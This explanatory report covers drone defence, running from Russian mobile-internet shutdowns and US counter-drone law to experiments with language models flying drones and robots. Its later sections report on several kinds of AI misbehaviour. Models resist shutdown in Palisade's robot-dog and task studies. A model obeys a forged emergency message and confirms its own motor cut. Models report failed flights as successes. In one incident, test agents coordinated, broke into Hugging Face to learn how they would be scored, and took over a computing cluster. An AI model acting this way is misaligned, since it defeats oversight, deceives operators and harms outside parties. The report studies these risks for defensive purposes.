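Other restrictions are hard to explain as drone defence. From the end of June 2025, outages spread in several regions to wired internet, which a drone in flight cannot use. The authorities also blocked WhatsApp, slowed Telegram, and promoted MAX, a state-backed messaging app, in their place. Blocking messaging apps could serve defence, since Russia's own Shahed drones have sent data through them, but MAX could carry such data too. The difference is that MAX's owners cooperate with the state, which makes it easier to catch drone pilots and to monitor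 everyone else.

Fear of drones and a desire for control probably both motivate the shutdowns. Fear of drones explains why shutdowns surged after Spiderweb and their pattern along the border, while the desire for control better explains which services Russians may still use. FREE Network's *Towards a Russian Internet?* (2026) shows that Russia had been centralising its means of filtering traffic for years before it needed them against drones.

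### How the emergency became permanent

Governors' incentives all favoured shutting down mobile internet. They would have to answer to the Kremlin if a drone strike succeeded while it was on, and they could claim that even an unnecessary shutdown had prevented a strike. Complaints about the shutdowns came mainly from residents and businesses.

In August 2025 the digital ministry announced a whitelist of services that would keep working during shutdowns. The first version, published in September, covered state media, government services and Russian social networks, and the ministry later added banks, shops and taxis. Shutdowns became easier to prolong because the list made them easier to bear. In March 2026 Sergei Boyarsky, who chairs the parliamentary committee on information technology, called shutdowns a "new norm".

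Aris (2026), in *Russia's mobile internet 'whitelist' mode has quietly become permanent*, cites data from the network-monitoring company Vigo on about a billion user sessions. In July 2026 only 30.5 percent of mobile sessions in central Russia ran without restrictions. The share was about 49 percent in Moscow and 12 percent in the Bryansk, Kursk and Belgorod regions. Even approved services failed at times, and by late July the website of Sberbank, the country's largest bank, would not load on any of the four big networks. National mobile data use fell by 22 percent in the first half of the year. CNews' *За такое недоразумение мы не платили* (2026) reported in October that Russians were turning to public Wi-Fi instead.

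In the spring of 2026, the head of VimpelCom, one of the big operators, proposed that subscribers keep full access if their operator could confidently tell that they were people and not software piloting a drone. This would be far less damaging than a blackout, but it would become less reliable if AI agents learned to use the network as people do.

In October the digital ministry was instead drafting uniform rules for adding sites to the whitelist, according to CNews' *Власти разрабатывают единые понятные правила, по которым сайты попадут в «белый список»* (2026). Later that month the ministry announced three days of restrictions in central Moscow for two international summits, with calls, Wi-Fi and approved sites still working (Antoniuk, *Moscow faces internet disruptions as foreign leaders gather for summits*, 2026). On the morning of 23 November, residents of Moscow and St Petersburg reported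 trouble with both mobile and home internet. Meduza's *Moscow and St. Petersburg residents report disruptions to mobile and home internet* (2026) did not identify a cause.

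## Who may stop a drone over a city: rules and practice in the United States

Until December 2025, no state or local police officer in the United States could legally bring down a drone. Federal law treats a drone as an aircraft, and a countermeasure used in a crowded American city can harm people and other aircraft and disrupt radio signals. In Russia, by contrast, officials can switch off mobile internet across a whole region because they fear a drone.

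### Why wartime methods do not suit a stadium

American forces learned to stop drones "where you don't have major population centers", as General C.Q. Brown, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, put it in CSIS's *Playbook or Rental?*, a study of the 2026 football World Cup. Soldiers on a battlefield seldom have to worry about where a drone comes down. Shooting or ramming a drone over a full stadium drops wreckage on the crowd, and a jammed drone could land on people too.

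Jamming can also disrupt emergency calls and the radios of the police and ambulance crews who respond. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) warned in May 2026 that uncoordinated counter-drone systems "can interfere with each other and leave critical gaps in coverage". American units had similar trouble in Iraq, but it was brief because convoys soon moved on. At a football match, it could last about two hours.

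The legal obstacles were just as serious. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) lists the criminal laws involved. Shooting down a drone could break the law against destroying aircraft. Intercepting its control link could count as wiretapping, taking over the drone as computer hacking, and jamming the link as illegal interference with communications.

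### Who could act before December 2025

Four federal departments had exemptions from these laws. From 2018, DHS and the Justice Department, which includes the FBI, could protect certain federal sites and major events under a section of the U.S. Code titled *Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft*. The armed forces could defend their own facilities under a military section with the same title. The Energy Department had similar powers under a section titled *Protection of certain nuclear facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft*.

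Everyone else had to ask federal agencies for help. According to CSIS, venues asked the FBI and DHS for counter-drone protection 121,000 times after 2018 and received it 77 times.

The DHS and Justice Department powers were also temporary. Congress extended them eight times between September 2023 and March 2025, sometimes for only a few weeks. They ran out on 30 September 2025 and lapsed during that autumn's government shutdown, according to Route Fifty's *Defense law includes expanded counter-drone authority* (2026).

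### What the SAFER SKIES Act changed

President Trump signed the SAFER SKIES Act into law on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence act. It renewed the two departments' powers until September 2031 and widened them so that federal officers may also use them to enforce the law or protect the public. Until the end of 2031, state, local, tribal and territorial police and prison agencies may also stop a drone that poses a "credible threat" to people, public gatherings, critical infrastructure or prisons.

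The U.S. Code now permits six kinds of action:

- detecting and tracking a drone, including by intercepting its control link
- warning the operator
- disrupting control of the drone
- taking control of it
- confiscating it
- using reasonable force to disable or destroy it

Local officers need special certification to disrupt a drone, take it over or use force. They may use only equipment on a federal list, and they must report each action within 48 hours. Stadium owners, power companies and security firms still can't stop a drone themselves. A report to Congress, due by 18 December 2026, is supposed to address whether owners of critical infrastructure need that power.

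The detailed rules, *28 CFR Part 124*, took effect on 1 July 2026, in the middle of the World Cup. Officers must choose the least disruptive method that will work, and they must not do anything more dangerous to the public than the drone is. They must also make reasonable efforts to confirm that the target isn't an authorised aircraft, a precaution against near-misses like the one with the film crew's drone at the 2019 Super Bowl. A commander can order a certified officer to hold back, but not to act against a drone that the officer doesn't consider a credible threat.

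Each operation needs a plan signed by a senior official, though a prison or power station can have a standing plan for up to a year. The agency must also notify the FAA within five minutes of activating its equipment. These rules are better suited to a football match planned months ahead than to a surprise attack, like Operation Spiderweb, on a place that nobody had planned to protect.

Training is the main bottleneck. To stop drones, officers have to attend a two-week course at the FBI's centre in Huntsville, Alabama, which had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies by 1 July. HSToday's *New Federal Counter-Drone Rule Gives Local Police and Corrections Agencies Authority* reports that officials expect about 1,500 agencies to be certified for detection in the first two years, but only 150 for stopping drones. The country has roughly 18,000 police agencies, so most cities would have to borrow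 a trained team, which the rules allow.

In October, 29 governors asked for more counter-drone training for law enforcement (Walsh, 2026, *Governors Seek Expanded Counter-Drone Training For Law Enforcement*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, called the single training site "an unnecessary bottleneck" (Crenshaw and Roberti, 2026, *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice*).

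Police also needed permission from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the airwaves and normally bans jammers. sUAS News' *FCC Takes Quick Action to Support Implementation of SAFER SKIES Act* (2026) reports that the FCC let companies import and sell approved equipment and gave police temporary permission to transmit. CTIA, the mobile industry's trade association, has asked the FCC to reconsider, arguing that the decision conflicts with the FCC's earlier interpretation of jamming, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026). Mobile companies have an interest in the outcome because their customers would lose service if police jammed carelessly.

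### Remote ID and geofences

Two other measures are meant to prevent trouble before anyone has to stop a drone. The first is Remote ID, an FAA rule that requires most drones to broadcast an identification number, their position, height and speed, and the location of the pilot's controller or the take-off point. The FAA began enforcing it in March 2024. Police nearby can pick up the broadcast and match the number to an owner in the FAA's register. Recreational drones under 250 grams are exempt.

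Remote ID helps police find careless pilots, who have no reason to hide, and may deter people who know the police can trace them. It doesn't physically stop drones, and it does little against someone who disables the broadcast or builds a drone without it.

The second measure is the geofence that a manufacturer builds into its drones. DJI, the Chinese company that makes most consumer drones, added no-fly zones over large parts of Iraq and Syria in 2017, during the fight against the Islamic State. A geofence can stop a user who lacks the skill or the will to alter the software. The Islamic State reportedly tried to get around the one over Mosul, and it also had home-made drones that DJI's software didn't control. A geofence also affects legitimate users of the same drones, such as journalists, aid workers and friendly troops.

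In January 2025 DJI stopped enforcing its geofences in the United States. Its app now displays the FAA's restricted areas and warns pilots who approach them, but they can dismiss the warning and continue. DJI argued that pilots are responsible for their own flights. That is reasonable, but the change removed a barrier that had worked best against people who didn't know the rules.

### The El Paso airspace closure

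Late on 10 February 2026 the FAA announced a ten-day closure of the airspace around El Paso, a Texan city on the Mexican border. The closure stranded some travellers before the FAA lifted it within hours. The Trump administration attributed the closure to an incursion by drug-cartel drones.

Anonymous officials gave a different explanation, telling the Associated Press that the Pentagon had let Customs and Border Protection (CBP) use an anti-drone laser (*Pentagon let CBP use anti-drone laser before FAA closed El Paso airspace*, Kim, Finley and colleagues, 2026). The German broadcaster DW reported that the FAA thought the laser could endanger air traffic and had planned to discuss it with the Pentagon on 20 February, but that the Army went ahead without the FAA's approval. ABC News' *FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute* (2026) also attributed the closure to a clash between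 agencies.

The target was probably not a drone. An official told NPR (2026) that CBP had apparently shot down a metallic party balloon, and one of ABC's sources also said it was a balloon. However, the Associated Press' *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) says the shot hit no target. The same article reports that two weeks later, members of Congress revealed that the military had used a laser to shoot down one of CBP's own drones, and that the FAA closed more airspace.

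None of these accounts mentions damage to an airliner. The FAA's precautions caused the disruption, which the agencies could probably have avoided by settling the safety questions before anyone fired. They have since done some of that work. By November, officials had completed a safety assessment of the military's laser, and five departments had agreed on a common process for vetting counter-drone equipment, according to Newsroom America's *Five Federal Agencies Expand Counter-Drone Effort to Protect U.S. Airspace* (2026).

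The laser has also had some success. In August, a military task force at the border shot down three drones in two days (Harper, 2026, *After back-to-back airspace blunders earlier this year, border task force shoots down*). The military said the drones were linked to cartels. But the more basic failure in February was misidentification, and a safety assessment can't help a crew tell a balloon or a friendly drone from a hostile one.

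### The World Cup and flights over military bases

The Pentagon's lead body for defence against small drones is Joint Interagency Task Force 401 (JIATF 401), set up in August 2025. In January 2026 the task force announced that the first purchase under a programme called Replicator 2 was two of Fortem's net-carrying DroneHunters, to protect American sites (Scher, 2026, *Joint Interagency Task Force announces first Replicator 2 purchase*). Two aircraft could protect only one or two sites at a time, and the announcement gives no figures on how often they succeed.

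The World Cup was a much larger operation, with 78 matches in 11 American cities over 39 days. Organisers chose equipment that was unlikely to hurt the crowd. The only physical interceptor they publicly selected was also a net-carrying drone from Fortem. Another system, Sentrycs, reads a drone's control link, takes control of the drone and lands it in a set place. About 60 local officers worked as temporary federal officers because the new rules for local police weren't ready when the tournament began.

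On match days, the no-fly zone around a stadium extended three nautical miles (about 5.6 km). Officials expected to have about 90 seconds after detecting a drone to decide what to do. A drone flying at 15 metres per second covers 1,350 metres in that time, so they must have expected either faster drones or first detections well inside the zone. In a city, a pilot can easily launch from inside the zone.

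The FBI detected more than 1,600 drones trying to enter the zones and seized more than 700 (Putman, 2026, *FBI agents seized more than 700 illegal drones during World Cup*). It seized 59 in Los Angeles (ABC7 Los Angeles, 2026, *59 drones were seized by authorities in LA during World Cup*). None of the 700 carried a weapon. Sebastian Gorka, the White House's senior director for counterterrorism, said the pilots were hobbyists and others who didn't know about the restrictions (Shepardson, 2026, *White House official says no weaponized drones seized during FIFA World Cup*).

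Seizing so many drones is a good result against careless pilots, but it did not test the defences against a determined attacker. The totals also don't separate drones that officers took over in the air from those they collected from pilots on the ground. Gorka called software the key to keeping drones out of prohibited airspace. Enforced geofences covering the stadiums would probably have prevented many of these flights, but DJI had stopped enforcing its geofences 18 months earlier.

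Deliberate attacks are also a risk. On 16 June federal prosecutors unsealed charges against five men accused of plotting to fly drones carrying explosives over a martial-arts event at the White House.

Flights over military bases are harder to count because most figures are classified. In *AFWERX moves to operationalize counter-drone analytics prototype as unauthorized incursions surge* (Vincent, 2026), a software executive quotes the head of U.S. Northern Command, which defends North America, as saying they happen once or twice a day. That would be roughly 350 to 750 a year. The commander reportedly couldn't tell whether flights were increasing or the bases were detecting more of them. The figure is second-hand, and the executive's company sells software for analysing such flights.

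The military still has little experience countering drones in cities. In September, Northern Command was preparing its first counter-drone demonstration in an urban area (Vincent, 2026, *Northcom’s next counter-drone demo will be its first in an urban area*).

### Rules written for a human pilot

American police could use their new powers against a drone flown by an AI agent, because federal law defines an unmanned aircraft as one that no person on board can control, whoever or whatever is flying it. Officers can also judge a threat by what the drone does, such as heading towards a crowd or carrying an unusual attachment.

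The rule on warnings fits AI agents less well. If time and equipment allow, officers should warn the "remote pilot-in-command" before they stop a drone. An AI agent might never receive the warning, or might ignore it. But failure to respond counts as a sign of a threat, so officers could more easily justify stopping a drone whose agent didn't respond. That seems sensible over a stadium, but it could also count against a harmless delivery drone whose software can't process warnings.

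The gentler ways of stopping a drone would be the first to fail if an on-board model flew it without a control link. Sentrycs needs that link to take over a drone, so of the two World Cup systems, only the net would still work. Radar, cameras and microphones could still detect the drone, and a stadium may use cameras and microphones without special authority under the Act.

Local police couldn't use a fully automatic interceptor such as Guardian 3, because a certified officer must personally carry out any action against a drone. This rule slows the defence, but it also gives the officer a chance to notice that the target is a balloon or a police drone.

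The statute lets officers disrupt "wire, oral, electronic, or radio communications used to control" a drone. If the agent runs in a data centre, a literal reading could include the internet connection between the data centre and the drone's ground station, which may be more than the drafters intended. A court might reject that reading, and local police can use only approved counter-drone systems anyway. Asking the data centre's operator to shut the agent down would usually be simpler.

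Punishment depends even more on finding a person. Someone who "knowingly operated" a drone during a serious crime faces up to five extra years in prison. Prosecutors could argue that a misuser who orders an agent to fly a drone is operating it, and could charge the misuser with the underlying crime in any case. If the agent is rogue, no person may have knowingly operated the drone. The threat of prison could still encourage owners to supervise their agents, but only if the law also punishes negligence.

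Aviation rules partly cover automated flight. The FAA's standard rules for commercial drones require a certified remote pilot who can direct the aircraft, even when software is flying it. In August 2025 the agency proposed rules for longer flights that would make companies responsible for largely automated drones, with staff to oversee them. Neither set of rules can prevent an agent from going rogue, but under both, a person or company is responsible for the drone and has good reason to help stop it.

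Remote ID could help police find that person. If an agent took over a lawful owner's drone and left the broadcast on, police could trace the owner, who might have an independent stop ready. Someone misusing a drone would be more likely to switch the broadcast off before take-off. An enforced geofence would also restrict a rogue agent that couldn't alter the drone's software. The warnings that replaced DJI's geofences don't offer this protection, because an agent could dismiss them as easily as a person can.

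## Language models in control of drones and robots

Language models can already fly ordinary drones on short, simple missions. Ramos Silva and Burke ran about 1,000 such flights in simulation, then had six models fly real quadcopters in a net cage. Most flights succeeded. The failures are also useful to anyone who may need to stop a drone, because they show which safety measures depend on the model's judgement.

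### From a typed request to a flight

The operator might ask, in plain English, for the drone to fly a square with 60-metre sides. The model chooses from 98 commands, and the researchers' program, DroneServer, checks each choice before passing it to the autopilot. DroneServer presents the commands through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools, so the researchers could swap one company's model for another's without changing anything on the drone. It works with PX4 and with ArduPilot, the other main open-source autopilot. ArduPilot's developers say more than a million vehicles use their software, including boats and ground robots.

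The autopilot adjusts the motors hundreds of times a second, while the models typically took between 0.6 and 3 seconds to make each decision. A drone flying at 15 metres per second covers 10 to 46 metres in that time. A language model can choose where a drone goes, but it is too slow to dodge an interceptor or chase a swerving car by itself. Those tasks need faster, narrower programs, like the on-board targeting software in Ukraine.

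Ramos Silva and Burke designed DroneServer assuming that the model might make mistakes or that somebody might trick it. The program limits the drone's height and speed and has its own geofence, separate from the autopilot's. Particularly dangerous commands, such as cutting the motors, need a second confirmation. If the checking software itself fails, it blocks the command. The checks typically took 0.12 milliseconds, too short a delay to affect the flight in practice.

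### A thousand simulated flights

Eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI attempted each of eight tasks five times with ArduPilot and five times with PX4. Two of the eleven were xAI's Grok 4.20 with and without step-by-step reasoning. The researchers judged the results from flight data, not from the models' own accounts. On the six ordinary tasks, success rates ranged from 76 to 100 percent with ArduPilot and from 60 to 100 percent with PX4. Most models reached at least 90 percent with either autopilot. At a 90 percent success rate, the chance of completing ten missions in a row is only about 35 percent if failures are independent.

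Longer missions succeeded less often. In one, the model had to find the nearest hospital on Google Maps, fly there and come back, and it succeeded in 37 of 51 trials. In another, it had to supervise a survey flight of more than ten minutes, and it succeeded in three of nine. DroneServer and the autopilot did better with a survey without a model supervising, even after the researchers cut off the program that had ordered it. Shutting down an AI agent may therefore leave its drone in the air, so whoever shuts it down also needs a way to recall the aircraft.

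The models were also bad at keeping time. In 110 trials, the operator asked the model to hover for about ten seconds. Only 26 hovers came within two seconds of that. The shortest hover lasted 1.1 seconds and the longest 26.7. The models had no clock and could let time pass only by issuing another command and waiting for the reply. An operator who wants a drone to land after five minutes should set that limit in the autopilot or in DroneServer, because an instruction to the model may not be enough.

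Operators also cannot rely on a model's report of a flight. In total, 123 real and simulated trials failed, and the models reported 62 of them as successes. In 30 of those 62, the model was repeating a false message from DroneServer, so the researchers were partly at fault. One model reported that its mission was complete but, in the same message, gave a position 1,209 metres from where the drone should have landed.

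All the successful models in the main trials ran in data centres. The researchers also tried small models on a laptop, which is closer to what a drone could carry. The two that finished the set of tasks succeeded only at the basic flight and the geofence test, and the laptop models typically took 14 to 35 seconds per decision. Another team's larger model, designed to run on board, produced five or six tokens (word fragments) a second and drew up to 220 watts, a heavy load for a small drone's battery.

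### Real aircraft for 22 cents

On 14 August 2026 the researchers moved to an outdoor cage about six metres across. They set a height limit of 3 metres and a speed limit of 2 metres per second, and a safety pilot stood by with a radio transmitter. In the main test, each model had to take off, hover, roll an imaginary die to choose a direction, fly exactly one metre that way and land. The task was new to all of the models.

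Models from five companies completed the task on both an ArduPilot drone and a PX4 drone, though the ten combinations took twenty attempts in total. A sixth model, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, needed five attempts because it spent too long reasoning. In one failed attempt, the overheating drone had begun landing by itself, and the model's correct command arrived about two-thirds of a second too late. Of the 27 scored trials on real aircraft, 25 succeeded.

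Using the models for the whole day cost $0.22, excluding the drones, the server and the people. The price of the AI would hardly deter anyone, whether they meant to use it honestly or misuse it. Aircraft and batteries would cost far more.

For these flights in the cage, the researchers changed one paragraph of the models' instructions to describe the aircraft as real rather than as a simulator. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 then added a health check before take-off that it had skipped in simulation. The model became more careful in this case, but the change is also a reason not to assume that a model will behave in the air as it did in a simulator.

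### A geofence and a radio switch

One of the simulated tasks was an order to fly 50 km north, far outside the geofence. The model refused in 48 of 110 trials. In the other 62 it tried to obey, and each time only DroneServer's geofence stopped the drone.

The researchers repeated the test on a real drone in flight, with a target 30 metres outside the fence. DroneServer rejected the command, and the drone held its position and later landed normally. The fence ran on DroneServer, outside the model, so enforcing the limit didn't depend on the model interpreting it correctly or complying with it.

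A geofence is less safe when the model can redraw it. During one simulated hospital mission, a small model drew a new geofence around the hospital and switched it on. The system then refused every command that would have brought the drone home.

The second confirmation gave less protection than the geofence. In another simulated task, the models received a forged emergency message with instructions to cut the motors, climb to 5,000 metres and erase the flight logs. Grok 4.20 without reasoning cut the motors in all ten of its trials, while the same model with reasoning refused in all ten. DroneServer required confirmation before cutting the motors, but the model could give that confirmation itself, and did. The height limit blocked every attempt to climb. Ramos Silva and Burke conclude that confirmation should come through a channel the model can't write to, but they have not yet built one.

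The safety pilot could stop the aircraft independently of the model and DroneServer, using a transmitter that sent its signal straight to the aircraft by radio. A switch on the transmitter cut the motors. The researchers tested the switch in flight on both types of drone, and both fell to the ground.

A fall from under three metres inside a cage is harmless, but over a crowd a switch that made the drone land would be safer, if there was time to land. The switch works only if the pilot is within radio range and realises that something is wrong. It still relies on the autopilot, so the operator has to prevent the model from changing the settings that control the switch. It also doesn't protect against deliberate misuse, because someone who intended to misuse the drone would not fit one.

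Even limits outside the model depend on accurate instruments. On the ArduPilot drone, nearby electronics heated the height sensor. When the propellers cooled the sensor at take-off, its reading changed as if the drone had climbed, so the autopilot flew lower while the display showed a steady height. A height limit based on that sensor would have been wrong by the same amount.

The researchers acknowledge that they designed these safety tests and ran them on their own system. No outside team tried to break it. The tests are good evidence that a geofence outside the model and a radio switch can work, but weaker evidence that they would withstand someone determined to defeat them.

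### How far a humanoid test applies to drones

Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, measured a more general physical skill in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* The firm gave models control of a simulated humanoid for ten household and industrial tasks, after letting each model practise.

Scores from such a test can't be read as success rates for drones, because they depend heavily on how much of the work the model does itself. In *Claude plays robotics*, an Anthropic study, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) connected language models to several robots in different ways. The models mostly failed when they had to move the joints directly. Real-time control of a legged robot would need about 83 commands a second, and the models managed fewer than one every two seconds. They did much better when they gave general directions to a ready-made controller that handled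 balance, but the best model still scored only 54 out of 100 on eleven navigation tasks with a four-legged robot.

A drone's autopilot is a ready-made controller of this kind and has worked reliably for years. Flying to a point on the map is also much simpler than picking up an object. A test on a humanoid robot therefore probably understates how well a model can handle a routine flight. In Ramos Silva and Burke's simulations, most models scored above 90 percent on routine flights.

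The study by Berman and colleagues may be a better guide to harder flights, in which a drone has to find something in a cluttered place and react to what it sees. The researchers found that models still failed at tasks that required them to remember a layout or work out where they were. With satellite navigation, a drone's model has to do little of this. If a defender jammed the satellite signal, the model might have to navigate by camera, and these weaknesses would matter more. Models have been improving quickly, so defenders may not be able to rely on these weaknesses for long.

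### The robot dog and its shutdown button

Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes an experiment that tested whether a model would try to avoid being stopped, which nobody checked in the drone tests. Palisade, an American group that studies risks from AI agents, gave a language model control of a four-legged robot and told it to patrol a room. The model could see through the robot's camera and send it movement commands. Pressing a big red button in the room, labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN", would shut the robot down at its next action.

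When the model saw a person press the button, it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown. This happened in 3 of 10 trials with the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. Ten physical trials are too few to show that the rates differ, since the true rate for the physical robot could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 60 percent. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown made the behaviour less common but did not eliminate it in the simulated trials.

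The button worked through software that the model could reach, so it was not an independent stop. The model could also see the person press it and had time to respond. The safety pilot's radio switch in California gave the model no such opportunity. The experiment is stronger evidence of the danger of a badly placed stop than of how often robots will resist a good one.

### Resistance or unclear instructions

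Palisade had earlier reported similar behaviour in an experiment with models that worked only on a computer. Each model was solving a series of arithmetic problems when it received a warning that its machine was about to shut down. Some models interfered with the shutdown and carried on with the problems.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offered a less alarming explanation. Researchers at the company studied the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro in Palisade's experiment and found that the model was trying to finish what it took to be its main task. When they told it plainly that allowing the shutdown took priority, it stopped resisting shutdown.

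A participant in a one-week project organised by BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, checked this on OpenAI's o4-mini. With Palisade's wording, the model resisted shutdown in about 15 percent of 100 runs, below the 23 percent Palisade had measured. With Google DeepMind's wording, it never resisted in another 100 runs, which suggests a true rate below about 3 or 4 percent. Palisade's wording had already told the model to allow shutdown even if it hadn't finished the task, so the improvement came from stating the order of priorities more clearly.

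Palisade's fuller results make it harder to attribute all of the shutdown resistance to unclear instructions. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reported more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Clearer and stronger instructions changed the models' behaviour, as Google DeepMind had argued, but some models interfered with the shutdown up to 97 percent of the time even when explicitly told not to.

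The models were also less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, than when it was in the request itself. This is a problem for drone operators, who would naturally put a rule about stopping in the system prompt.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a philosophical critique, accepts that some leading models resist shutdown in some situations. But it argues that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models could equally count as evidence against widespread resistance. That is a fair reason not to generalise from the 97 percent figure. The models that Schlatter and colleagues name also date from 2025, and newer ones may resist shutdown more or less often.

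The most likely explanation is that these models gave too much priority to finishing their tasks. The results can be explained without assuming a wish to survive. This makes the problem easier to fix, since a company can train its models to put stopping first and an operator can write clearer instructions. But a drone that ignored a recall order to complete a survey could still endanger the people below it. An independent stop works whichever explanation is right, which is a good reason to fit one before the dispute is settled.

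### Guardrails against misuse

Researchers have repeatedly bypassed the built-in safeguards of robots controlled by language models. A common response is to add a guardrail, a separate program that inspects the robot's instructions, plans or actions and blocks any that look dangerous. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six guardrails on simulated household robots. It used 300 safe instructions and 300 harmful ones, such as starting a fire, and disguised the harmful ones in five different ways.

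Without a guardrail, 48 percent of the attacks caused the harm the attacker wanted. Every guardrail reduced that figure, but none was both safe and convenient. The table shows three of the guardrails, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the robot's model.

| Guardrail | Attacks that caused harm | Safe instructions blocked | Checking time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | – | – |
| AgentSpec | 36% | 3% | almost none |
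| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 20% | 3% | under 1 second |
| RoboSafe | 6% | 91% | 23 seconds |

AgentSpec compares each action with fixed rules. Llama Guard is a model trained to recognise unsafe requests, and its row shows the version that reads only an instruction's text before the robot starts planning. RoboSafe uses a language model to check every action just before the robot carries it out. It is by far the best at preventing harm, but it also refuses nine out of ten safe requests, which makes the robot nearly useless.

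Suppose 10 of every 1,000 instructions are attacks. Without a guardrail, about five of them cause harm. Llama Guard reduces that to two and wrongly blocks about 27 safe instructions. RoboSafe reduces it to fewer than one but wrongly blocks about 900 safe ones, so most owners would switch it off within a day.

The guardrail Llama Guard missed 40 percent of attacks when given only the text and 54 percent when also given pictures from the robot's camera. Wang and colleagues suggest that the ordinary household scenes in the pictures made it less sensitive to the suspicious instruction. A guardrail on a drone could have the same problem, since most of what a drone's camera records is harmless too.

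A better compromise may be possible. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits each instruction into parts, discards the harmful ones and checks the plan for the rest against one safety rule after another. No attack succeeded on two test sets totalling 167 instructions, and in a separate test the system correctly completed all 40 entirely safe instructions. It also blocked every attack on one of the sets when the attacker could see its internal decisions.

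These tests used written plans, though, which no physical robot carried out. The result from 167 attacks is also consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2 percent. The method calls a language model many times for each plan, so it probably suits a drone on the ground better than one in the air.

Checking a plan in advance has a more basic limit. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* that an action can make sense in words and still be physically dangerous, and that the same action can be safe in one situation and harmful in another. For example, descending 10 metres is safe over an empty field but could kill someone over a street. Simple limits on where and how high a drone may fly are less sophisticated than a guardrail that assesses intentions, but they apply throughout the flight and take almost no time to check.

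Such guardrails mainly protect honest owners from strangers who manage to give their robots instructions. They don't protect against a misuser who owns both the drone and the model, because that person can remove them. If a misuser relies on a model in somebody else's data centre, the company running it can keep its own checks in place.

### When one drone in a group is compromised

Researchers have done little work on what happens in a group of robots when somebody takes over one member, or when one member's model goes wrong. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier surveys and notes that the main one on language models in groups of robots mentions security only as a challenge. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) lists the safety of whole fleets as a topic for future research.

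If each drone has an independent 1 percent chance of being compromised, a group of 100 has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one compromised drone. The operator of a large group should therefore plan for a compromised drone. If the drones share a software flaw, the risks are not independent, and an attacker who can take over one drone may be able to take over all of them.

How far the damage spreads depends on what the drones share. Ramos Silva and Burke put their drones and server on a private network with no openings to the internet. Before that, one of their simulators would have accepted commands from anyone online. The private network keeps outsiders away, but they acknowledge that a compromised machine already on it can bypass that protection. If one server runs the geofence for a whole group, anyone who controls that server can change the fence for every drone. Running a fence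 on each aircraft as well would limit the damage.

False reports are another danger. The models in the drone trials often accepted DroneServer's false reports that a mission was complete, even when the flight data contradicted them. They would probably also accept a false report from another drone that a landing site was clear. A model that directs a group of drones should check such reports against independent measurements before acting on them.

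Stopping the group involves a similar problem. If each drone accepts a landing order from any other, one compromised drone could ground them all. If they accept it only from the operator, a compromised drone can't ground the others, but the operator needs a working link to each aircraft.

### Real incidents

The experiments took place in simulators, laboratories and a net cage. They show that a language model can fly a drone and that some models interfere with a shutdown, but they can't show whether an AI agent has already flown a drone harmfully or against its operators' wishes outside those settings.

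Ma and colleagues mention accidents in which robot arms misunderstood instructions such as "move quickly" and damaged equipment or nearly injured people. The nearest example in the air is Russia's V2U drone, but its software handles a much narrower range of tasks than an AI agent, and the people who launched it intended it to attack.

A real incident involving an AI agent could be hard to recognise. The autopilot receives the same commands whether a person or a model sends them, so the wreckage might not show which of them was flying. DroneServer logs every command that a model requests and every one that it refuses. A log like that would let investigators tell, but someone misusing a drone would have no reason to keep one.

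## Stopping AI agents that run in data centres

An AI agent that flies a drone over a communications link may run in a data centre hundreds of kilometres away. Whoever controls the data centre's computers can stop the agent without finding the aircraft. OpenAI had this kind of control in July 2026, when agents it was testing broke into another company's systems, but it took eight days to begin shutting down the test.

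### The Hugging Face break-in

The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, on computers that OpenAI intended to keep off the internet. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reconstructs what happened next. About 1,200 agents that should have been working separately found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how OpenAI would score the test. Each agent's task was to attack a particular program in the test, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, so this was a case of rogue agents, not misuse.

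The main exchange of messages began on 8 July, and the agents got into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of them, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended those runs, but could not identify it. Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring had flagged the intrusion, and the company locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

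According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company began to investigate on 19 July, after an alert about unusual activity on its own systems. OpenAI's technical report records that the alert came at 12:03 UTC and that staff began stopping the test at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents gained administrator control of one of the company's computing clusters. By 23 July staff had reported shutting down all work that used the main model's family, but they did not find and shut down the last version on OpenAI's computers until 29 July, ten days after the investigation began.

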